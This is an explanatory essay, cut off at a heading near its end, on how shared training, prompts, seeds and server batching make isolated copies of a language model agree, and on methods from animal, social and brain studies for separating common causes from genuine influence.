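# Correlated outputs of identical language-model copies as a confound in measuring interaction

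## Copies of a model and two explanations for matching outputs

Copies of a language model are separate running instances of the same trained system. Developers often run them in groups, for example to debate a question, trade in a simulated market, divide up a programming task or post on a shared forum. Their outputs often match. One explanation is that the copies affected one another. Another is that they had the same training, and often the same instructions, and would have produced matching outputs without any contact. An observer who counts every match as a sign of interaction will report interaction among copies that never interacted. Statisticians call the shared training and instructions a confound, meaning a hidden factor that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

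### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. To produce text, a computer combines the weights with the context, which is all the text a copy receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and messages from other agents.

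Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe text generation in two steps. The computer calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the context so far, and then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the new token to the context and repeats both steps until the answer is complete.

Chance enters only through the draw. Suppose that after some context the weights give "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. A thousand runs from that context will yield about 800 times "yes". A further setting, the temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token i a score s(i), the probability of that token at temperature T is

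P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T), summed over all tokens j.

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Temperature thus changes how often copies choose a token other than the most likely one, but not which token is most likely. Near T = 0, copies almost always choose the most likely token, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at T = 0. Experimenters have long used temperature to control the amount of noise, but this is no longer possible with some recent models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, and a developer's post in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows a similar error from OpenAI's interface.

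Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is sampled token by token too, so the contexts of two copies given the same prompt can differ after a few words.

### What copies share

A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as the others but its own context. Copies therefore share everything training stored in the weights, including knowledge, habits of phrasing, typical mistakes, and preferences among equally good options. They do not share memory, so text in one copy's context affects another copy only if something transfers it. Their random draws are normally separate too.

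Depending on the set-up, copies may also share standing instructions, a question, the date, a document or a list of options in the same order. An operator who launches fifty agents from one script usually gives them all nearly the same context.

Information can pass between copies without a direct message. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents shared a store of entries. In simulated worlds where a listing had shown an agent an entry by another agent, an agent then read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 worlds in one implementation and 280 of 286 in a second. Copies that share a folder are therefore not isolated, even if they cannot address each other.

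### Common cause and influence

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Max Weber described people on a street who all put up their umbrellas at the same time when a shower begins. They are reacting to the rain and not to each other. If Z is the rain and A and B are two pedestrians, Z acts on both A and B, and neither pedestrian acts on the other. The rain is a common cause, a factor that acts on several agents at once and makes their outputs alike.

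Influence is a change in one agent's output caused by another agent's output, so that A acts on B. A pedestrian who has not yet felt a drop may see other umbrellas going up and reach for her own. On a real street both processes can run together, and a count of open umbrellas does not reveal how many people looked at the sky and how many looked at their neighbours. (Weber drew his own line in a different place. He excluded purely reactive imitation from what he called social action, because he cared about the meaning people attach to others' behaviour. For the question here such imitation counts as influence, since the imitator would have acted differently without the other person.)

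The philosopher Hans Reichenbach put this in terms of probability in a book published posthumously in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. If C alone is responsible, the correlation disappears both among the cases where C occurred and among the cases where it did not, which Reichenbach described as C screening off A from B.

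His example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after a tainted meal and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but even without contagion both are ill on 7.3%. When both are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is about 0.88, so a single night doesn't establish the cause. If the leading lady can also infect the leading man, the food accounts for part of the excess and contagion for the rest, and the illnesses remain somewhat correlated even among only the nights with tainted food or only the nights with untainted food.

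A correlation that remains after sorting cases by a common cause is evidence of influence only if the investigator has sorted by every common cause. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes two unacquainted commuters who both tend to skip the 8 a.m. train when it is full, and also when it lacks a dining car. If the days are sorted by crowding alone, their choices remain correlated because of the dining car. Copies of a model share many such factors. A researcher who holds the question constant but overlooks the order of the options can mistake the remaining correlation for influence. The same entry gives the example of bread prices in Britain and water levels in Venice, which are correlated because both have risen for centuries, though presumably they have no common cause and neither influences the other. Two agents whose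 outputs drift over a long run can look connected in the same way.

### Ten copies and a random number

Copies of a model that are asked separately for a random number can often return the same one. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested such requests with 75,600 separate calls across six models, seven languages, three number ranges and six temperatures. In the range from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 returned 7 in about 80% of cases. A newer model also repeated its answers in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sampled each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 with written reasoning switched off. When asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the same one every time.

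If each copy returns 7 in 80% of calls, all ten return 7 in about one trial out of nine (0.8 to the tenth power is 0.11). Ten fair draws would all match about once in a billion trials. Someone who expected fair draws would suspect collusion, even though no copy could see another's answer. The common cause is partly the shared weights, which carry a preference for 7 that Coronado-Blázquez traces to human-written text, since people also favour 7 as a random-looking number. The prompt is also part of the common cause. At temperature 2.0, Gemini 2.0 returned 7 in all 100 calls in English but in only 34 of 100 in Japanese.

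A general rule lies behind the example. Let W stand for the weights, cA and cB for the two contexts, and yA and yB for the two outputs. With separately drawn sampling noise and no messages,

P(yA, yB | W, cA, cB) = P(yA | W, cA) × P(yB | W, cB).

For someone who already knows the weights and both contexts, seeing A's answer does not help predict B's. The weights and cB fix every probability used to generate B's answer, including any written reasoning, and the only other input is a series of random draws made separately for B. Any dependence between the answers across many trials must therefore come from what the two copies' weights and contexts have in common.

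The equation can fail if two copies run from the same random seed, or if a server returns one stored answer to both, because the noise is then no longer separate. It also fails in this form once someone pastes A's answer into B's context, because cB then contains yA. One copy can influence another only through the other's context, so an analyst who holds B's full context fixed also holds A's message fixed and removes the effect under study.

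### Mutual information and null models

Agreement is not the same as dependence. Two copies that always return 7 agree on every trial, yet one copy's answer gives no news about the other's, which was certain anyway. Mutual information measures dependence. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log2 [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ], summed over all pairs of values.

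Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For the two actors, it is about 0.06 bits over all nights and zero among nights with the same kind of food. It has no direction and does not identify causes. Suppose that a pair of Gemini 2.0 copies received an English prompt on some trials and a Japanese prompt on others, and that both copies returned 7 more often for the English prompt. If one copy returned 7, the prompt was more likely to be in English, so the other copy was more likely to have returned 7 too. The mutual information between their outputs would be positive even if the copies had no contact.

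Any such number has to be compared with a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the effect being tested for were absent. The choice of null model determines what a departure from it means. Ten copies that all return 7 depart from fair draws, which shows that the model is biased toward 7. Their outputs may still fit independent draws at the model's own rates. If they don't, the outputs are statistically dependent, which could be due to a common cause or to influence between the copies. To isolate influence, the null model has to reproduce what the same copies would do in the same contexts without contact.

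*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a case in which copies of a model made choices that were far from independent, even though they could not influence one another. Four separate calls to one model each chose whether to participate in an activity, with no communication between them. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f is the fraction that participated and q is the target, here one third. The null model was four independent choices, each to participate with probability p. Such a group is unanimous with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. When p is one third, this probability is about 21% and the expected loss is 0.056.

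When each agent's prompt contained its own random identifier, a long string of digits with no bearing on the task, losses stayed between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four prompts contained the same identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. Losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, although the average participation rate held steady. The choices largely fitted a simple rule in which an agent reads the identifier as a fraction between 0 and 1 and participates if it is below the target, which would lead four copies with the same identifier to make the same choice. Adding an instruction to choose at random and independently of the other agents reduced the effect, but 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected.

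In the condition without any identifier, the four prompts in a group were again identical, yet GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choices. Gemini never participated, so its groups always agreed, as independent choices at a rate of zero would. Identical prompts alone did not produce much dependence. That required a detail that was the same within each group but changed from group to group. Anyone who saw only the choices in the shared-identifier groups would be right to reject independence but wrong to conclude that the agents had communicated.

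### Who needs the distinction

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) examines whether a set of agents forms a group or is only a collection of individuals. To answer that question, researchers need to distinguish the effects of interaction from those of a shared prompt. Statistical dependence among the agents does not show that they form a group if the same prompt would produce it in agents that never interact.

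This matters to designers partly because every message between agents uses tokens and time. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) measures what communication adds by comparing agents that exchange outputs with agents that do not. For GPT-4o, text messages reduced the divergence among outputs to about 0.82 of its level without communication, but in groups of three, divergence was higher with messages than without them. Copies that are already similar before they exchange messages are also less useful for checking each other. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies observing a teammate in the card game Hanabi were all wrong at once far more often than they would be if their errors were independent, mostly because some teammates were harder to read than others.

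Auditors face this problem when they have to judge whether agents that move together in a market are coordinating. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that similar agents can respond in step to common information, and that a count of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. For financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a way to control for part of the common cause. A regression predicts each agent's action from the observable state of the market, and the analyst then correlates the residuals between pairs of agents. A high correlation means that the agents act alike beyond their fitted response to the visible state. It does not prove contact, because two copies with the same weights may react in the same odd way to a price level that a linear regression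 fits poorly. An auditor would still have to find a channel between them or see how they trade without one.

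## How studies of animal and human groups separate a shared cue from influence

Biologists have long had to distinguish influence between animals from responses to a shared cue. When a herd turns or a shoal gathers in one corner of a tank, the animals may be following each other, or each may be reacting to the same slope, predator, food or water temperature. *Considering landscape heterogeneity improves the inference of inter-individual interactions from movement data* (Fronville, Blaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mammals in dry country whose tracks converge at a water hole. An analyst who leaves the water hole out of the data may conclude that the animals were seeking each other's company.

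The same authors simulated pairs of animals that ignored each other but responded to the same landscape. Analyses that included only the other animal's position often showed attraction that did not exist, and in landscapes with barriers these errors became more common as the barriers covered more ground. Adding habitat quality to the analysis mostly removed the false attraction in landscapes where both variables could be fitted, and it did not hide real attraction between animals programmed to seek each other out. In one scenario, however, two animals walked from opposite sides towards a resource in the middle. Habitat quality rose almost exactly as the distance between them fell (correlation −0.97), so no regression could have separated the effects of the two variables.

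### Adding habitat to movement models

A common tool for this work is the step selection model, which compares each step an animal took with other steps it could have taken from the same place. If x(k) lists the features of possible location k, such as its vegetation and the number of other animals nearby, the probability that the animal moves there is

P(k) = exp(b · x(k)) / Σ exp(b · x(j)), summed over all the locations on offer.

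The fitted weights b measure how strongly each feature attracts or repels the animal.

In *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure* (2017), Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues fitted such models to 25 wild baboons from one troop in Kenya. GPS trackers logged each baboon's position every second. A drone mapped about two thirds of the area the baboons had covered in the 14 days analysed, with a precision of about 5 cm. Models with both habitat and social features predicted held-out steps better than models with only one kind. The best single predictor of where a baboon went was the number of troop-mates that had been there in the previous four and a half minutes.

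Many baboons may cross the same spot in quick succession simply because the ground is easy. The analysis therefore included a variable for whether any other baboon had used the location at any time during the study, and recent use still ranked first among the predictors of where a baboon went. The analysis also compared the influence of roads with that of troop-mates. A baboon that started on a road was as likely to choose an off-road location as one on the road when three or four more troop-mates had walked through the off-road location.

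The control accounts for permanent features of the ground, but it would miss a patch of food that appeared briefly and drew several baboons in succession. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues think this unlikely because the troop was eating widely scattered food, such as grass roots and prickly pear fruit, but they did not map the food.

Torney, Lamont and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the rules of social interaction in migrating caribou*, filmed herds from a drone in the Canadian Arctic and obtained 12 hours and 40 minutes of individual tracks. They modelled an animal's direction over each two-second step as a weighted average of its previous heading, a heading based on the environment and a heading based on its neighbours. They compared eight models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. Lower values are better. Relative to a model in which caribou only tend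 to keep going the same way, the environmental model scored −1,768 and the six models with social interaction scored between −2,933 and −3,265. In the best model, animals moved closer together and copied each other's direction, and a neighbour's influence faded with distance.

Nobody had mapped the trails or obstacles, so the researchers estimated the environmental heading at each point from the average direction in which the other herd members crossed it. Caribou that follow a leader in single file produce the same average as caribou that each follow a trail, so the model may attribute some of the leader's influence to the environment. A cue that lasts only a few seconds hardly affects the average, so the model may attribute its effect to the neighbours.

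### Shuffling the observations

Researchers who cannot measure the relevant environment can sometimes build a null model from the animals' movement tracks. *A wrap-around movement path randomization method to distinguish social and spatial drivers* (Gahm, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that shifts each animal's whole track forward or backward by some number of days and moves any days that run past one end to the other. Each animal still visits the same places in nearly the same order, but its timing no longer matches that of its companions. An older method shuffles the days of each track at random, which can make an animal appear to jump overnight to a distant place.

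They applied both methods to 75 griffon vultures, about 70% of the local population, tracked for 124 days in the Negev Desert. Two birds counted as interacting if they flew within 1 km of each other in two consecutive ten-minute intervals. All the vultures interacted more often, and with more partners, than in the randomised data, even when the randomisation shifted tracks by no more than a day.

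The comparison assumes that a place is about as attractive on the shifted day as on the original one. Vultures eat carcasses, which draw birds for a few days and then disappear. Shifting a bird's track by a week places it at the site when there is nothing to eat, so birds that met only because of the food appear to have sought company. Gahm and colleagues suggest shifts of one or two days for a resource that changes every three to five days. These shorter shifts help with carcasses, but vultures also ride rising air, which can come and go within a day, so some of the extra meetings in the real tracks may still reflect shared air currents.

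The shuffling method also has to match the research question. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, distinguish two common procedures. Shuffling the raw observations produces networks in which the animals have no social preferences. Shuffling the names on a finished network preserves its structure and tests whether a trait, such as sex, is related to an animal's position in it. A researcher who tests a trait by shuffling the raw observations may get a false positive because the animals have social preferences unrelated to that trait. In some of their simulations, this happened more than 30% of the time. They reduced the rate to 5% by subtracting each animal's median score in the shuffled observations from its actual score, then shuffling the names.

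### Giving the cue to only some individuals

An experimenter can avoid much of this by controlling which animals respond to the cue. In *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives*, Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five young zebrafish to expect food where a light came on. The researchers showed the lights to groups of ten other fish without giving them food, and these fish did not approach. They then ran 160 trials without food in 20 mixed groups, each with five trained fish and ten untrained fish that could see the light but had not learned to swim to it.

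The untrained fish now approached the light too. A neural network used each fish's movements to estimate when it started to react. On average, the first trained fish reacted after 0.5 seconds and the first untrained fish after 1.2 seconds. The delay alone would be weak evidence of influence, since the untrained fish could be slower to notice the light. The comparison with their own earlier behaviour makes influence much more likely. That comparison is imperfect because the untrained fish had eaten just before their earlier sessions and may have been hungrier in the mixed test. Testing fifteen untrained, unfed fish would show how much hunger matters.

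Researchers have tested great tits on a task with two solutions, neither of which the environment favours. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning and recombination* describes an earlier experiment near Oxford in which birds could slide a small door on a box left or right to reach a mealworm. The experimenters released birds trained on one of the two solutions into wild subpopulations. Hunger or cold weather might lead all the birds to try the box, but wouldn't explain why one subpopulation pushed left and another pushed right.

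### Manski's three effects

Economists and sociologists can rarely train some of their subjects and not others. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski examined when data on group behaviour can show whether a group influences its members. He distinguished three reasons people in a group behave alike. In a school class, a pupil's marks may rise because classmates' marks rise (an endogenous effect), because classmates come from educated families (a contextual effect), or because the whole class has a good teacher (a correlated effect). Only the endogenous effect is influence in the sense used here, because one person's behaviour affects another's.

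A simple linear model shows the difficulty. Let y be a pupil's marks, m the average marks in the class, z the pupil's family background, z̄ the class average of z, and w the quality of the teacher:

y = a + b·m + c·z̄ + d·w + e·z + noise.

Here b is the endogenous effect, c the contextual effect and d the correlated effect. Averaging over a large class gives

m = [a + (c + e)·z̄ + d·w] / (1 − b),

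and substituting this for m in the first equation gives

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + b·e)/(1 − b)]·z̄ + [d/(1 − b)]·w + e·z + noise.

The average marks drop out of the equation because z̄ and w already determine them. A regression can estimate four coefficients, but these depend on five unknowns, so many combinations of b and c fit equally well. Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell whether a person moves the mirror image or the image moves the person.

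If the researcher has measured everything relevant about the teacher, a non-zero coefficient on z̄ still shows that classmates matter in some way, through either their marks or their backgrounds. This conclusion fails if part of w is missing and good teachers tend to work in classes with educated parents. The algebra also assumes that effects are linear and that the researcher knows who belongs to which group. According to Manski, researchers cannot infer the influence of groups without prior information about them.

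### Why friends' behaviour does not settle the matter

Manski's analysis concerned group averages. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that data on individual friendships generally don't isolate influence either. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is their word for influence along those ties. Their example is two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian. A shared taste for thrills may have led both of them to jump, and also to become friends through a love of roller coasters. Or the bridge may have been collapsing while they were both on it.

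The proof uses a lasting trait that nobody has measured, such as thrill-seeking. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his trait. Because similar people become friends, Joey's trait is evidence of Ian's, and Ian's trait affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore helps predict Ian's next action even if Ian pays no attention to Joey. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour, or for other traits that fail to capture the hidden one, does not remove this connection.

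If the hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, observational data cannot determine the size of the contagion effect without further assumptions about how these variables are related. This does not imply that contagion is rare. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring enough of the trait to account for its effect on either behaviour or friendship, or by running an experiment.

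Some researchers had hoped to detect influence using one-sided friendships, but the asymmetry they looked for can appear without any influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so the regression coefficient for Joey's effect on Ian should be larger than the one for Ian's effect on Joey. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence. The first coefficient was larger in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when it should have been larger in about half if asymmetry were a reliable test.

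They also outline a test that ignores friendships. It repeatedly splits the population into random halves and checks whether one half's past helps predict the other half's future beyond what the other half's own past predicts. Under their assumptions, one half's past can help on average only if there is influence. They warn that the test may have very little power. It also requires that no external cause affect both halves, and *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) lists shared surroundings, along with homophily, as a nearly universal problem.

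### Pseudo-pairs and shuffled trials

Neuroscientists who record two brains at once have to account for shared cues. People who watch the same film show similar brain activity even if they watch it alone and on different days. *What binds us?* calls this induced synchrony, to distinguish it from synchrony that arises when two people adjust to each other. Researchers measure induced synchrony using pseudo-pairs, which match recordings of people who had the same experience but not together.

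De Felice, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, recorded brain activity in 27 pairs of people, using caps that track blood oxygen with light. Each pair sat side by side with a divider between them and watched a two-minute cartoon without words. They then talked about other things for about 20 minutes and watched a second episode. For comparison, the researchers formed pseudo-pairs of people who had never met and had seen the same cartoons at different times. Real pairs showed more similar activity than pseudo-pairs in two of the eight regions examined. After the conversation, similarity in a third region also rose more in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs.

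These effects are tentative, because De Felice and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. The control also does not rule out homophily. Because of pandemic rules, every real pair came from one household, and the partners had known each other for almost seven years on average. De Felice and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who were closer in a social network responded more similarly to films they had watched alone. Real pairs could therefore respond more alike than pseudo-pairs even if sitting together had no effect.

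Comparing the same groups in two conditions helps address the objection that members synchronise because they are already alike. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* compared real groups with pseudo-groups in ten brain regions, both while people discussed moral dilemmas or similar questions and while they looked at a fixed point. Real groups were more synchronised than pseudo-groups in all ten regions during discussion and in none during fixation. Lasting similarity between members should appear in both phases, unless it only matters when people have something to respond to. However, two members listening to a third may still synchronise because they hear the same words, without affecting each other.

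Researchers who record individual nerve cells use a related control. They present the same stimulus many times and count how often cells A and B fire together. Then they pair A's response on one trial with B's response on another. If a(k) is 1 when cell A fires on trial k and 0 otherwise, and b(k) does the same for cell B, the excess is

average of a(k)·b(k) − average of a(k)·b(l), with l ≠ k.

The shuffled pairs come from different trials with the same stimulus, so subtracting them removes whatever the stimulus produces on every trial. It does not remove the effect of a common cause that varies from trial to trial. Suppose an animal is alert on half the trials and drowsy on the rest, and each of its cells fires with probability 0.8 when it is alert and 0.2 when it is drowsy. Two unconnected cells then fire together on 34% of trials, but on only 25% of shuffled ones. In the experiment by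 Ezaki and colleagues, a shuffle between groups would likewise fail to remove the correlation caused by the shared random identifiers.

### What differs for copies of a model

A researcher who has a language model's weights can restore a copy's context and run it again, with or without another agent's message, as often as needed. Nobody can return a baboon to the state it was in before its troop-mates moved. The copy also keeps no memory of earlier runs, whereas a zebrafish carries its experience of each trial into the next. The researcher can easily isolate copies too, by giving them the same prompts without any messages, which gives something close to an ideal pseudo-pair. Researchers who have only logs of past interactions can't run these tests, so they are in much the same position as the vulture researchers.

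The common cause, however, is much stronger. Members of a species differ in age, experience and temperament, and these differences help statistical models. Torney and colleagues found that calves relied more on their neighbours than large bulls did. Copies lack most of these differences. In the classroom equation this amounts to giving all pupils in a class the same background, so that z equals z̄ and

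y = [a + (c + e)·z + d·w] / (1 − b) + noise.

A regression now gives a single coefficient for z that mixes a copy's own tendencies with every social effect, so the test that could at least show that ordinary pupils' classmates mattered in some way no longer works. Splitting the population into random halves doesn't help either if all the copies receive the same slowly changing news, because each half will help predict the other even if the two have no contact.

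An experimenter can still give a cue to only some copies, but the others may produce the same answer without it. If five copies are told to answer 7 when asked for a random number, and ten uninformed copies also answer 7, the match is weak evidence of influence, because copies of several models usually choose 7 anyway. An answer that uninformed copies rarely give on their own would be a much better cue.

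## How alike isolated copies of one model are

For short answers, a model's probabilities determine how often two isolated copies will agree. Suppose that in some context the model gives k possible answers the probabilities p1, p2, ..., pk. If two copies have this context and separate random draws, both give answer i with probability pi × pi. Adding up all the answers gives

P(agree) = p1² + p2² + ... + pk².

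Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that two isolated copies agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so about 24 pairs would match without any contact. Three equally likely answers would give a 0.33 chance of agreement, the lowest possible for three answers. At temperature 0.5, the original probabilities become about 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, and the chance of agreement rises to about 0.83. These figures assume one-token answers without written reasoning. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token in turn.

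Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call this sum the collision probability. Its reciprocal, the effective number of choices, is 1.85 in the example, so the model behaves as if it were choosing between slightly fewer than two equally likely answers. Long texts almost never match exactly, so the paper instead uses the expected value of a similarity score between 0 and 1.

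### Weights and post-training

Some of a model's most common answers date from its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. On average, the most common answer to a prompt made up 63% of all answers to it. Word frequency doesn't explain this, because choosing among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is would have given an average of 12%.

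Parikh also examined several base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. They already ranked the panel's favourite answer first among its top answers, usually about six, for 56% to 68% of prompts, compared with 17% by chance. But their freely generated answers varied widely. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave the panel's favourite only 23% of the time.

Developers then adjust the model in several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. This raised OLMo's share of favourite answers to 54% and reduced the entropy of its answers, a measure of their spread, from 3.2 to 1.4 bits. Two later stages, which train on preferences between answers and on rewards, had little further effect. Part of the change from fine-tuning may reflect that base models follow instructions poorly. But fine-tuning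 can also introduce a favourite. When asked to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers, whereas the fine-tuned version chose it in 27 of 198.

The training examples seem to matter as much as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, drawing 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the outputs differed in meaning. A version fine-tuned on reasoning examples from two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning. A version with more varied examples lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23% during preference training. The final versions kept 38% and 34% of the original diversity, while models trained only on rewards, without either stage, kept 93%. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning for the second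 version started from the fine-tuned first version.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of Python problems, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. Suppressing the model's written reasoning did not restore diversity, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on than with it off. This is compatible with the suppression result because Parikh measured how unusual an answer was among other models' answers, not how much one model's answers varied.

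### Instructions, tools and history

The same wording also affects all copies that share instructions. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond and 27% were sapphire. When the prompt asked 44 of the models for a precious stone, 88% of the answers were diamond. Even a request for originality can produce a common answer. When asked for an unusual fruit, the same 44 models chose durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

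If two copies have different instructions, their probabilities may differ too. With probabilities p1, ..., pk for one copy and q1, ..., qk for the other, the chance of agreement is

P(agree) = p1·q1 + p2·q2 + ... + pk·qk.

If one copy gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the two agree 29% of the time. Assigning roles that favour different answers can therefore make copies less alike. Tools can make copies more or less alike, because their output enters the context. A search engine that returns the same pages to every copy makes the contexts more similar, while a random-number generator that each copy calls separately makes them differ.

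Copies may also share a history, for example if an operator starts them all from one saved conversation. If the history differs between groups, copies in the same group can agree more often than expected from the overall frequencies of the answers, even without contact. Shared identifiers had the same effect in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

### Seeds

When copies have identical contexts, their outputs differ mainly because of sampling noise. The noise comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. Suppose the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as long as that answer's probability, and chooses the answer whose segment contains the next pseudorandom number. Two copies with the same context and seed then choose the same answer 100% of the time instead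 of 54%.

A shared seed can also align copies whose contexts differ slightly. For example, if one copy gives three possible outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the copies agree 49% of the time when each draws its own random number. When both use the same number, they disagree only if it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, so they agree 90% of the time. A researcher who resets the seed before every call, perhaps to make an experiment repeatable, therefore adds a common cause of agreement.

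### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most likely token, so in theory copies with the same context produce the same text. In practice, the computer can calculate slightly different scores for the same context, because it stores numbers with limited precision and so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

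Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token ranks first when two scores are nearly tied. After that, the two contexts differ and the texts can drift apart. Copies launched together may therefore affect each other's scores without seeing each other's text. This effect depends on server load, not on what another copy wrote, so it isn't influence in the sense used here.

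Thinking Machines Lab gave one Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the texts matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such software, and cites evidence that hardware type and number format also change outputs at temperature zero.

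Fixing the seed does not solve this problem, because a seed controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds produced occasional differences, concentrated at a few token positions.

Some services also ignore the temperature setting. Parikh repeated the one-word prompts, requesting a temperature of zero, and for 47 of the 105 models the answers varied as much as before. These included every Claude model in the panel and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. A researcher who requests temperature zero should check how much repeated answers still vary.

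### The Artificial Hivemind

Most measurements of longer answers use embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar content usually get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

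In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this measure on 25 models. At temperature 1, they drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. They then averaged the similarity over all pairs of responses for each model and query. This average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query combinations. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, at temperature 2, similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of response pairs.

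Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Different models do not share weights, so this similarity must have other causes, such as the shared query and overlapping training data. These presumably also explain much of the similarity between copies of one model.

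For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired responses at random from the whole pool, and these pairs had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. But such pairs usually answer different queries, and two competent people answering the same query would easily score higher. In the current version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues say the random pairs only give a sense of the scale and are not a matched baseline for responses to the same prompt.

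### A stricter comparison

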